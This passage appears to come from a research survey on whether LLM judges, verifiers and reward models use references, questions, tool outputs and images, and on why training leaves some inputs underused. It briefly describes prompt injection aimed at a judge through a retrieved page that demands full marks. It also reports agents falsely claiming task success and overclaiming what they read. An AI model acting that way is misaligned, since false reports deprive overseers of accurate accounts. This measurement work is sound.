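Extra information helped when the judges had little prior knowledge. Alloula and colleagues gave judges a short explanation of the unfamiliar terms in 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.06, or about 10%. Explanations of regional terms in the multilingual prompts gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already knew the terms. Irrelevant explanations did no notable harm on either set.

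*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that judges were more responsive to changes in policy. The models it tested, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku, reacted strongly and in the right direction when a strict policy became lenient. They also changed some verdicts when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning, so some of their response to a new policy may be due to its wording. The type of policy change can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, since Alloula and colleagues also tested a change in strictness. The studies also used different judges, policies and test prompts.

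### Should a judge overrule a wrong reference?

A judge that refuses to accept that Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man is right about the world, so counting the refusal as a failure can seem unfair. Real references also contain errors. *LazyMem* (2026) audited 314 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory for long conversations, and found that 19 of them (about 6%) had a wrong reference answer.

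A judge that follows a wrong reference can penalize good work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI agent that correctly flagged a contract for lacking mandatory tax clauses. A software bug had labelled the contract as compliant, and the judge followed that label and marked the agent's answer as a false alarm.

Judges can also underrate correct answers when the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that people considered factually correct but that didn't match the reference. Judges that saw only the reference gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

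*Judging Against the Reference* acknowledges that its swapped answers can be implausible, but argues that a judge's job is to grade against the reference it receives. Some datasets deliberately use answers that are false in the real world, and correct answers can change over time or differ between regions. If a judge uses its own belief instead of the reference in these cases, the score no longer measures what the evaluator specified, and the evaluator may not notice.

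The judges' own answers would also be a poor basis for correcting references. GPT-4o's answers to the 1,000 questions from NQ-Open disagreed with the reference on 327, and GPT-5's on 351. Some of those references may be wrong or outdated, but a judge that overruled every reference it disagreed with would replace about a third of the answer key. GPT-5 evidently didn't do this when grading, since it followed even absurd references more than 90% of the time.

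A judge that follows the reference also makes mistakes in the reference easier to find. In one set of 47 contract tests, a faulty reference required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No honest answer could pass, so *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* treats a perfect score on that set as a warning. A perfect score would no longer be a warning if the judge quietly overruled the faulty reference.

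Following the reference is therefore easier to justify when the purpose is to measure agreement with a fixed answer key. Even then, the judge could grade against the reference and separately report that the reference looks wrong, so that a person can check it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* supports a similar division between grading and checking. In 624 answers, grading against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Matches were therefore usually reliable, but many mismatches needed to be checked against independent facts.

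Documents require more caution than reference answers, because the evaluator often hasn't written or read the documents. Sun and colleagues warn that a judge that follows its context blindly is more exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. For example, a retrieved web page could contain a line telling the judge to give full marks. Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are more vulnerable to incorrect or irrelevant information. A judge should therefore use a document as evidence about the facts, but take grading instructions only from the evaluator.

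## Do judges of reasoning, code and agents use the question, test results and tool outputs?

Judges of maths solutions, software fixes and AI agents usually react when the question or a tool's output plainly contradicts the answer. They do much worse when the relevant text is missing or they have to work out what it implies. Their inputs are also harder to use than a reference answer, because the model being judged wrote much of the text, including comments on how well its work went.

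### Deleting the question and replacing it

A judge needs the question to decide whether an answer is right, and its use of the question can be tested in the same way as its use of evidence. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input of open reward models that score step-by-step maths solutions. They sampled 32 solutions to each question, scored each one with and without the question, and plotted the absolute differences between the two scores. For a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing half the solution. Leaving only the final answer changed them most. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent.

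They also tried replacing the question with a wrong one instead of deleting it. Pairing a solution with another problem's question changed the scores more than deleting the question did. Replacing the numbers in the right question with random ones changed the scores most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. This shows that the models did not ignore the question entirely.

The next table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four sets of maths problems when the reward models picked the best of eight solutions. A stronger model wrote the solutions for the Skywork row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

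| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on final outcomes | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on single steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Deleting the question eliminated 29% of the gain from selection for the Llama model trained on outcomes (3.0 of 10.4 points), although Xu and colleagues call the loss from deletion minor. When given the wrong question, both Llama models chose solutions that were worse than those obtained without selection.

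In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how a wrong question affects the scores that general-purpose reward models give. They scored each response in HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, under its own prompt and under four prompts chosen at random. The wrong prompts lowered the scores of seven reward models by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations on average. For 88% to 99% of responses, the score was higher under the right prompt than under all four wrong ones, where chance would give 20%.

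A reward model might give some prompts higher scores whatever the response is, so the researchers repeated the test with one stock reply in place of every response. The right prompt then scored highest 19% to 21% of the time, as expected by chance, so the drop in score came from the mismatch between prompt and response. However, an unrelated prompt is an easy mismatch to notice. When the wrong prompts asked for something else on a related task, the score dropped by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations, which is a smaller drop for most of the models but still a large one.

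The two studies are compatible because a missing question and a wrong question have different effects. Suppose a solution reads "14 boxes of 6 pens make 14 × 6 = 84 pens". A judge without the question can still check the multiplication and guess what the question was. A judge given a question about 15 boxes can notice the contradiction. In a similar pattern with images, GPT-5.1 deducted far more points for an answer to the wrong question than for missing evidence.

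The studies also differ in what they compare. Xu and colleagues rank solutions to the same question, and deleting the question could lower every solution's score equally without changing the order. Removing the prompt has a much larger effect when a judge compares responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt in another rated dataset, HelpSteer, with the same instruction. Depending on the model, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 before the change and −0.03 to 0.15 after it.

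Deleting the question also can't show how a judge treats a coherent solution to a misread question, which is the error a judge most needs the question to catch. Altering the numbers comes closest to testing this, but a large change in score doesn't show that the score moved in the right direction. The wrong-prompt figures come from open models, so they may not hold for the strongest judges of late 2026.

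### Verifiers that run tests and verifiers that read records

For code, a verifier can run tests on a proposed fix or read the *record* of the agent's work (its thoughts, commands and their outputs). Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built one of each in *R2E-Gym* and compared them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub. Their 32-billion-parameter coding agent solved 34.4% of the problems in one attempt. Given 26 attempts at each problem, it produced at least one correct fix for 64.4% of them, which is the score a perfect verifier would reach by picking from those attempts.

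The verifier that runs tests has a second agent read the project and write new tests for the reported bug. A program first discards fixes that do worse than others on the project's existing tests, then counts how many of the new tests each remaining fix passes. The verifier that reads records is a 14-billion-parameter model trained on correct and incorrect attempts. It receives the problem, the record and the final fix, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

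| Verifier | Problems solved with the chosen fix | Share of the possible gain over one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Reads records | 42.8% | 28% |
| Both combined | 51.0% | 55% |

The combination works well because the two verifiers fail in different ways. A verifier that runs tests always uses their results, but the tests may be uninformative. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the top-ranked correct fixes from the top-ranked wrong ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug or failed even on the correct solution. For a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong fixes and failed correct ones.

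Jain and colleagues combine them by keeping only the fixes that the reading verifier ranks highest, then adding its score to the number of tests each fix passes. Since that score is between 0 and 1, it mostly breaks ties. If two fixes each pass seven tests and the reading verifier gives them 0.8 and 0.3, their totals are 7.8 and 7.3, and a fix that passes eight tests still beats both. Skipping the initial filtering lowered the result from 51.0% to 49.8%, probably because more wrong fixes could then benefit from bad tests.

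The researchers also trained a reading verifier on the final fix alone, without the record. It solved 37.6% of the problems, 5.2 points fewer than the version with the record. They argue that the fix alone determines correctness, so the verifier with the record must rely on other cues, such as the agent's comments. In one wrong attempt that the verifier accepted, the two passages with the most attention were the agent's statements that its fix worked. Attention shows where a model draws information from, but it doesn't reliably show what caused the verdict.

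Legitimate evidence could also explain the 5.2 points, because the record includes the results of commands and tests that the agent ran. A verifier that learned to use those results would also do worse without the record. A direct test would change a test result in the record from pass to fail, keep the fix and the agent's comments the same, and check whether the score drops. Like an evidence-free baseline, a new verifier trained on fewer inputs can't show what the original verifier relies on.

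A case study in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) comes closer by giving verifiers the same proposed actions with and without the outputs those actions would produce. The verifiers disagreed about whether the agent should patch the code at once or first check what the existing tests required. The case study covers only this decision, so it can't show how often seeing the outputs changes a verdict.

### Deriving a value from a tool's output

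When an agent calls a tool, it has to supply values such as a date or an account number. A judge can check each value before the call runs, but the correct value often isn't written in the user's request. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested how seven judges handle such cases. Five were open language models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the other two, CLM and Jev, return a probability instead of text.

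In one example, a user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport, and the agent requests the details of vehicle 657356933. That number is correct and comes from an earlier search result of 8,560 characters, where it first appears at character 2,946. The judges received only the first 1,000 characters, as is often done to save space, and all four judges shown rejected the number.

Ma and colleagues measured the problem by setting each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values, and then comparing acceptance rates for values from different sources:

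derivation gap = share of correct visible values accepted − share of correct values from another source accepted

A value is "visible" here if it appears in the part of the conversation the judge can read. For values that appeared only in text cut from the judge's input, the gap was 56 to 81 points. Missing information could explain that gap, but the judges also had trouble with default values on a benchmark where nothing was cut. For example, a weather tool's instructions might say to use metric units unless the user asks for others. The judges could read such rules, yet they were 14 to 51 points less likely to accept correct defaults than visible values. Defaults and visible values were correct at nearly the same rate, so the judges had no good statistical reason to distrust the defaults.

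In a more controlled experiment, the correct value was in a list of eight entries returned by an earlier tool call. It was either second, where the judge could see it, or last, after the cut. A wrong value was visible in both cases. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%.

| What the judge received | AUROC |
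|---|---|
| Correct entry visible | 92–100% |
| Correct entry cut | 40–49% |
| Full history, nothing cut (three judges) | 98–100% |
| Correct entry cut, but a derived reference added | 98–100% |

The judges clearly used the tool output when they could match a value to it. When the correct entry was missing from the output, they generally scored a wrong value that appeared there above the correct one, although they could not have known which was right. Judges that ignored the tool output would not show this pattern, so the problem was that they relied too much on whatever value they could see.

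The derived reference in the last row comes from a method that Ma and colleagues call DeRef. A separate model, which is not shown the agent's proposed value, reads the full history and writes down what the value should be and where it comes from. The judge receives this note along with its usual input. In the main experiment, DeRef improved the AUROC of all four judges on all three benchmarks, by 1.4 to 22.1 points.

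The note helped more than extra context or reasoning did. On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark with long tool outputs, the judge Qwen3.8-27B had an AUROC of 85.5% with the full history, 90.3% when it reasoned before judging, and 96.0% when it had the note and did no reasoning. The model that wrote the notes had already done the reasoning, so the judge only had to compare two values.

The benefit depends on the note being correct. When the researchers replaced the correct value in the note with a wrong one, judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often on the two benchmarks with errors made by real models. In the question-answering tests, however, many judges did not follow a swapped reference. The likely reason is that training may give a judge a strong prior about who played the Elephant Man but none about the number of a rental car. The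 seven judges did not include the largest general-purpose models, which might derive more of these values on their own.

### Agents that check their own work

An agent that can run commands can gather its own evidence instead of depending on text that someone else selected. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands. They rebuilt the computer's state at the point where each agent first had a complete solution and ran the benchmark's official check on it. They could then compare the true result with what the agent's own checks had shown.

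The agents checked their solution 99.5% of the time. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and only 51.5% of solutions that passed were correct.

That last figure is so low partly because most first solutions were wrong. The averages imply that about 31 in 100 were correct. About 28 of those 31 passed the agent's checks, and so did about 27 of the 69 wrong ones, so a solution that passed was only slightly more likely to be correct than wrong.

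Under the study's definitions, a solution passed if the completed checks exposed no defect, so most of these misses came from checks that didn't test the right thing rather than from ignored evidence. Agents are more likely to have ignored evidence when the checks did expose an error. They repaired only 49.4% of those errors, with a range from 23.7% to 75.7%, but an agent may take a test result seriously and still fail to find a fix. Luo and colleagues don't separate those failures from cases where the agent ignored the result.

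### When the tool output itself misleads

A judge that uses a tool's output faithfully can still reach the wrong verdict if the output is misleading. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this in a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents for the year 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported that it had searched a document's full text when it had stopped after a million characters.

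Jeffries wrote false answers based on such outputs, for example that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three verifiers then judged whether the tool's output supported each answer, seeing either the misleading wording or a clear version. In that example, the clear version said that the list showed the first 20 of 4,772 documents. The verifiers accepted 30 false answers about search limits, incomplete results and estimated page numbers all 90 times with the misleading wording, and rejected them all 90 times with the clear wording.

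This is a swap test that reverses the correct verdict, and the verifiers passed it perfectly. They reasonably accepted the false answers given what they could see. However, the answers were blunt, and some of the clear outputs also included guidance on how to interpret them, so subtler errors might be harder to catch.

A fourth type of error came closer to ignored evidence, because the verifiers often didn't apply the relevant fact even when it was in the output. The archive numbered documents and scanned pages separately, and agents often gave a document number when the user had asked for a scan number. The clear wording labelled each number as a document number. Three verifiers each judged ten false answers of this type. They accepted the false answer in 14 of 30 verdicts with the labels and 18 of 30 without them.

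In another experiment, Jeffries varied both the facts and the instructions. Two verifiers judged each of 46 false answers that agents had actually written, which gave 92 verdicts in each condition.

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking verifiers to judge correctness didn't help when they lacked the facts. Giving them the facts helped only partly when they were asked whether the answer was supported, because an answer can match the tool's output and still be false. A verifier can therefore accept many answers because of the tool's output or the instructions it was given, even when it uses its evidence well.

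### The agent's account against the record

An agent's final message often says the task is done, and a judge needs to check it against the rest of the record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested such claims on tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program compares the final database with the correct result. In 616 of 1,730 failed conversations, the agent falsely claimed success. For example, an airline agent might say it has processed a refund when the database contains no refund.

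None of the five judges tested, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, had an AUROC above 0.65 for telling these false successes from real ones with any of the prompts. Records with phrases such as "successfully" received completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the true result. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks, although it had the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

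The 0.65 limit held even when Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the user's requests and the tool outputs, so the agent's confident wording can't be the only problem. It also held when the judges received the full specification of what the agent should have done. The judges evidently made poor use of the tool outputs, but the test doesn't show whether they overlooked them or couldn't work out the final state from them. Results were even weaker on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, but there the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls, which may not contain enough evidence for a verdict.

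Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested more directly whether judges use records by hiding parts of them. Seven models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, judged each of 2,203 items from four benchmarks in full, with some of the evidence hidden, and with that evidence restored. To hide evidence, the researchers merged several steps into one, showed only the result of a helper agent's work, or removed older history.

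Of the verdicts that were correct with the full record, 31.0% failed when merged steps hid the details, 30.9% when a helper's work was hidden, and 20.3% when older history was missing. Restoring the evidence recovered 85.5% of the failures and spoiled only 5.2% of the verdicts that had survived, so random variation can explain only a small part of the effect. These judges therefore used the hidden steps in many cases. The verdicts that survived are harder to interpret, because the remaining text may have been enough to justify them.

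This test counts both wrong verdicts and missing verdicts as failures. Judges that answered directly tended to give wrong verdicts, while those that first had to cite their evidence more often declined to decide. With merged steps on one benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed 18.3% of the time when answering directly and 33.2% when citing evidence. Declining may be the right response when the evidence is gone, so the higher rate is not necessarily worse. Sheshanarayana and Goli therefore count the two kinds of failure separately.

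Other evaluations are designed to compare an agent's claims with the record of what it did. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares a judge that sees only the goal and the final answer with one that sees every step, and has a separate error label for claims that no tool output supports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a program records which files an agent saw, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compares that list with the agent's claims about what it read, so the judge doesn't have to search the full record. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) also uses programs to check the final state of simulated services, alongside model judges that agreed with human reviewers in 92% to 100% of audited cases.

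A judge's high agreement with people doesn't show which part of the input produced its verdicts. A swap test on a long record would check this by keeping the agent's account the same and changing one decisive tool output so that the correct verdict reverses. Jeffries's experiment does this for single outputs and short answers, but direct tests are still missing for long records and for test results given to code verifiers.

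## Why does training leave some inputs underused?

A reward model learns mainly from preference pairs that it gets wrong or is unsure about. If it can predict the preference in most pairs from the wording of the answers, few pairs are left that could teach it to use the image. A model with only two features shows how this happens, and small neural networks behave similarly. The same mechanism probably affects judges, although they start from pretrained models that most of this theory doesn't cover.

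### A reward model with two cues

Suppose a reward model scores each answer on two features. The text feature x_t measures the wording, for example how free the answer is of unrequested detail. The visual feature x_v measures how well the answer matches the image. The score is

s = w_t x_t + w_v x_v

and both weights start at zero. In every training pair, the preferred answer leads by 3 on the text feature and by 1 on the visual feature. The margin m, which is the difference between the two scores, is therefore

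m = 3w_t + w_v

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is −log σ(m). With a learning rate of η, each step of gradient descent adds these amounts to the weights:

Δw_t = 3η σ(−m)

Δw_v = η σ(−m)

Both updates contain the factor σ(−m), the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. The text weight grows three times as fast as the visual weight and multiplies a feature three times as large, so the text supplies nine tenths of the margin throughout training. In the table, one unit of training is the amount needed to reach a margin of 4 with very small steps.

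| Training | Margin | σ(−m) | Margin from text | Margin from image | Margin if the text cue is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 3.6 | 0.4 | −3.2 |
| 52 | 8 | 0.0003 | 7.2 | 0.8 | −6.4 |

The last column is for a new pair in which the better answer has the worse wording. At a training margin of 4, the model gives the better answer only a 4% chance of winning. The visual cue favors the better answer and its weight has the right sign, but the text outweighs it. Further training only lowers the better answer's chance.

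The text cue also slows learning from the image. Without it, one unit of training would raise the visual weight to about 1.6 instead of 0.4.

A few pairs with misleading text would help a lot. Suppose one training pair in 20 had its text cue reversed, and the model had the weights from the third row. It would get those pairs wrong, so their factor would be 0.96 instead of 0.018. They would supply about three quarters of the update to the visual weight and push the text weight down. A shortcut that almost always works is therefore more harmful than one that often fails. The results of Li and colleagues fit this pattern, since removing the images reduced their reward model's accuracy less on POVID, where the text shortcut is nearly perfect, than on VLFeedback. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only weak support.

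*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the shrinking factor as a form of hard-example mining, because it concentrates training on pairs whose margin is still small. This is useful when the large-margin pairs are easy for the right reason. But it also reduces training on pairs whose large margin comes almost entirely from the wording.

### Gradient starvation

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. Results about ordinary classifiers with a similar loss are therefore relevant.

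*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this problem *gradient starvation*. In its example, the features differ in frequency instead of size. Every item in a class contains one feature, and only some also contain a second. Either feature is enough to identify the class, but the trained network is not confident about an item that contains only the rarer one. In preference data, a stylistic mark may appear in almost every pair, while a particular visual error, such as a wrong count, appears in only a few.

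*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that when the learning of two features is linked, making the stronger feature even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is roughly linear in its weights.

The researchers also trained a small nonlinear network to separate two groups of points in a plane. With the original points, the network used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for preventing overfitting didn't change this.

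*Gradient Starvation* notes that ignoring the weaker feature can even prevent overfitting when the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in the training data. A judge may therefore lose little accuracy by ignoring images, as long as new answers contain the same stylistic marks as its training data.

More direct evidence comes from *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026), which tracked gradients in networks that process graphs with several modalities. In one design, the part that handled images received a strong gradient at first, but this gradient faded after the dominant modality quickly reduced the shared loss.

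### The greedy learner hypothesis

*Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a network trained on several modalities comes to rely on the one it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the others. The paper calls this the *greedy learner hypothesis*.

They tested it on networks with two branches, one for each modality, that exchange information at several layers. To measure how much one branch depends on the other modality, they replaced the information from that modality with its average over the training data. If A is the branch's normal accuracy and A′ is its accuracy after this replacement, the *conditional utilisation rate* of the other modality is

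u = (A − A′) / A

In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information about depth, while the depth branch lost only 1% without information about colour. The network as a whole therefore made almost no use of colour.

A modality can have a low rate even when it has a lot to add, as one experiment with handwritten digits shows. Each example had a grey image and a coloured image. The colour was a good guide to the digit in the training data but a poor one in the test data. A network given only the grey images scored 99%, while an ordinary network given both scored 45%. The second network could have used the grey images but relied on colour as a shortcut, much as a reward model can rely on wording.

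Utilisation rates need a trained network and test data, so Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues also defined a measure that they could follow during training. For each set of weights θ, they divide the squared size of the gradient G by the squared size of the weights:

μ(θ) = ‖G‖² / ‖θ‖²

This measures how strongly a training step changes those weights relative to their size. The *conditional learning speed* of the second modality, given the first, is

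s = log( Σ μ(θ′) / Σ μ(θ) )

Here θ denotes the weights of the branch that processes the first modality, θ′ denotes the weights that bring in information from the second, and the sums run over all training steps so far. A positive value means the weights for the second modality have changed faster.

Across 167 networks trained on three tasks, differences in learning speed between the two branches had much the same distribution as differences in utilisation. When the two inputs were identical, neither branch had a consistent advantage. The similar distributions alone don't show that differences in speed cause the imbalance in utilisation, but an algorithm that balanced the speeds also made utilisation more even on average, which suggests that they do.

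### A phase with only one modality

In the two-feature model, both weights grow from the first step. Networks with more layers can instead learn one modality almost completely before they start on the other.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, compare linear networks with one and two layers, trained to minimise squared error on uncorrelated inputs. With one layer, each input's weight grows as if the other inputs weren't there. With two layers, the inputs share weights, and the network learns each pattern in the data along an S-shaped curve:

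a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / ( e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀ )

In this formula, s is the strength of the pattern, a(t) is how much of it the network has learned by time t, a₀ is a small starting value and τ sets the time scale. Suppose a text pattern has strength 3, an image pattern has strength 1, and both start at 0.001. By the time the network has learned 99% of the text pattern, it has learned only 6% of the image pattern. A one-layer network would reach 99% of both at the same time.

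A network can learn the less useful modality first. This is called *superficial modality preference*, and *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives a toy example in which the modality learned first reduces the loss less. The phase in which a network learns from only one modality lasts longer when the two inputs merge in a deeper layer. If the network also has far more weights than the task requires, a long phase can leave it permanently biased toward that modality.

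Deep linear networks eventually recover from a poor start when they have enough data, but Kleinman and colleagues found that nonlinear ones may not. They fed the two halves of each image into separate pathways of an image classifier and blurred one half during the first part of training. They then trained the classifier on sharp images for another 180 epochs (passes through the data). If the blurring had lasted long enough, the units in the last layer still responded only to the pathway that had always received sharp images. Both halves were equally informative during those 180 epochs, so the early blurring must have caused the imbalance.

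### Modality competition

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove that chance can also decide which modality a network learns. Their network has a one-layer encoder for each modality and adds the encoders' outputs to sort items into K classes. Each class has a characteristic feature in both modalities, but in a small share of items one modality has too little information. Training starts from small random weights and uses gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss.

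According to the theorem, the trained network will almost certainly make no errors on its training data, but one of its encoders will usually have learned too little. If there are K classes, that encoder tested alone gets at least 1/K of new items wrong, which is the error rate from missing one class of average size entirely. Random guessing would get all but 1/K of the items wrong, so Huang and colleagues overstate the result when they call it almost random guessing. A network trained on a single modality does better, because it fails mainly on items where that modality lacks the information.

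The random starting weights matter because a response that starts slightly larger also grows faster, which widens its lead. In the simplest case that the theorem covers, an encoder's response to a feature grows at a rate proportional to its own square. If two responses start at 0.010 and 0.011 with the same constant of proportionality, the second reaches 1 when the first is still at about 0.10, so a 10% lead has become a tenfold one. The loss then begins to fall, and the slower response stays small for the rest of training.

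This happens separately for each class, so a network may learn some classes from images and others from text. It is more likely to learn a class from the modality with the stronger signal, but there is always some chance that it learns from the weaker one instead. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a real network to classify items from pictures and text. For classes such as "fabric" and "business", its image encoder scored zero, although a network trained only on images had recognised some of those items.

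### Features lost in joint training

Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, measured how much accuracy each encoder loses when a network trains on two modalities together. They froze the trained encoders, fitted a linear classifier to each one's output and compared its accuracy with that of an encoder trained alone. Their datasets included VGG-Sound, which contains video clips labelled by sound, and UCF101, which contains clips of human actions. One of the modalities was optical flow, which records the movement between frames.

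| Dataset and encoder | Trained alone | Trained jointly | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, images | 23.2% | 15.6% | 7.6 points |
| VGG-Sound, audio | 45.2% | 43.4% | 1.7 points |
| UCF101, images | 77.1% | 75.7% | 1.4 points |
| UCF101, optical flow | 75.0% | 48.1% | 26.9 points |

A modality can be underused even when it is almost as good as the other one. Optical flow was nearly as informative as images when each was used alone in training, but it lost far more than images did in joint training.

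Du and colleagues explain the losses with a model in which networks learn the most predictive features first and stop once they make no training errors. With two modalities, a network reaches that point after learning fewer features from each. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) gives a different explanation, in which single neurons in the layers that combine the modalities respond to features from both and entangle them.

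Joint training also has benefits. For some VGG-Sound classes, the jointly trained network's accuracy was higher than the sum of the two separate networks' accuracies, because it had learned combinations of sound and image that neither network could learn alone.

### What carries over to judges

Judges depend on such combinations even more than these classifiers do. An image alone doesn't show which of two answers is better, so a reward model has to learn whether the answer matches the image. Du and colleagues set visual question answering aside for a similar reason, because one image can have different correct answers depending on the question. We therefore can't use their table to predict how much a judge would lose. Still, a model can detect a stylistic mark from the answer alone but has to compare the answer with the image to check a match, so it plausibly learns the stylistic mark first.

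Judges also start from pretrained models instead of random weights. Huang and colleagues exclude pretrained encoders from their analysis and suggest that pretraining helps because it extracts good features from every modality. In Li and colleagues' reward models, the vision encoder was frozen, so preference training couldn't erase what the encoder had learned and could only affect how the language model used its output.

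Pretraining can give text an advantage over images. Most of these models combine a language model trained on trillions of text tokens with a vision encoder trained on much less data. The language model can already represent many properties of an answer's wording before preference training begins. In the two-feature model, this would correspond to a larger text feature.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* comes closest to testing this case, because it trained linear layers on top of a frozen pretrained model. A layer trained on one set of pairs learned to recognise a caption's author, while the same kind of layer trained on another set learned to detect false descriptions. The pretrained model therefore already represented useful visual information, and the training pairs determined whether the layer used it.

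Kleinman and colleagues make the stronger claim that pretraining a model on text and adding vision later produces representations that miss information available only from text and images together. Their experiments used pairs of images, so this is an extrapolation, and some later results contradict the general claim. For instance, Gemini 3.5 Flash often changed its verdict when a small edit to an image made a false claim true. Models can evidently learn to combine text and images well enough to do this, whatever order their developers trained them in.

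Reward models can fail on misleading text, and giving more weight to pairs that are hard to judge from text has improved them. Both findings fit this mechanism but are indirect evidence for it. Tracking the gradient that reaches the visual features during preference training, as *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* did for graphs, would test the explanation more directly.

### Does attention show which input a model uses?

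Many researchers look for neglected inputs in a model's attention, the weights that control how much each token contributes at each layer. A token is a small unit of input, such as part of a word or a patch of an image. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, studied ten pairings of models and benchmarks, using nine different models. They define a Modality Dominance Index (MDI):

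MDI = (attention to text / number of text tokens) / (attention to other input / number of other tokens)

An index above 1 means the average text token gets more attention than the average token of the other modality. In the last two layers, the index was 33 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on image questions and 158 for VideoLLaMA3-7B on video. It was above 1 for every pairing except the one with graph data, where it was 0.2.

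These numbers don't mean the models ignored the images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B received an average of 3,584 image tokens and 119 text tokens per question. The image tokens together got 54% of the attention, even though each one got very little.

The index also changes when the information stays the same. Repeating the audio tokens ten times raised it from 1.2 to 8.7 for Qwen2-Audio-7B. Removing 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered it from 15.6 to about 3.5, whether the researchers removed tokens at random or kept the most informative ones. But accuracy fell from 33.2% to 30.3% with random removal and was 33.7% with informed selection, so the index did not reflect the difference in how much the image helped the model.

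In another test, Wu, Tang and colleagues sorted questions into five groups by their index and removed the images. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 30% to 10% in the group with the most text-heavy attention and rose from 15% to 20% in the group with the least. They conclude that the model gives too little attention to images when they matter most. The result also shows that the model depended most on the image where its attention seemed to favour text. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 5%, so the groups may have been small, and the test covered only one model.

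Attention can mislead because it measures how much weight a token gets, not what information the token carries. In later layers, a text token may carry information the model copied from the image earlier. A token with a large weight may also have little effect on the output. Wu, Tang and colleagues therefore describe their indices as diagnostic statistics, not causal measures of a modality's importance.

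*Tri-PvP* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect modality bias from the internal states of each layer in two models that take text, images and audio. Bias towards images or text was easy to detect, generally from the early layers onwards, while bias towards audio was harder. This helps to locate where a bias appears, but a classifier can also detect information that has no effect on the model's answer. Showing that a judge uses an image therefore still requires a swap test.

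### Parametric knowledge is a different cause

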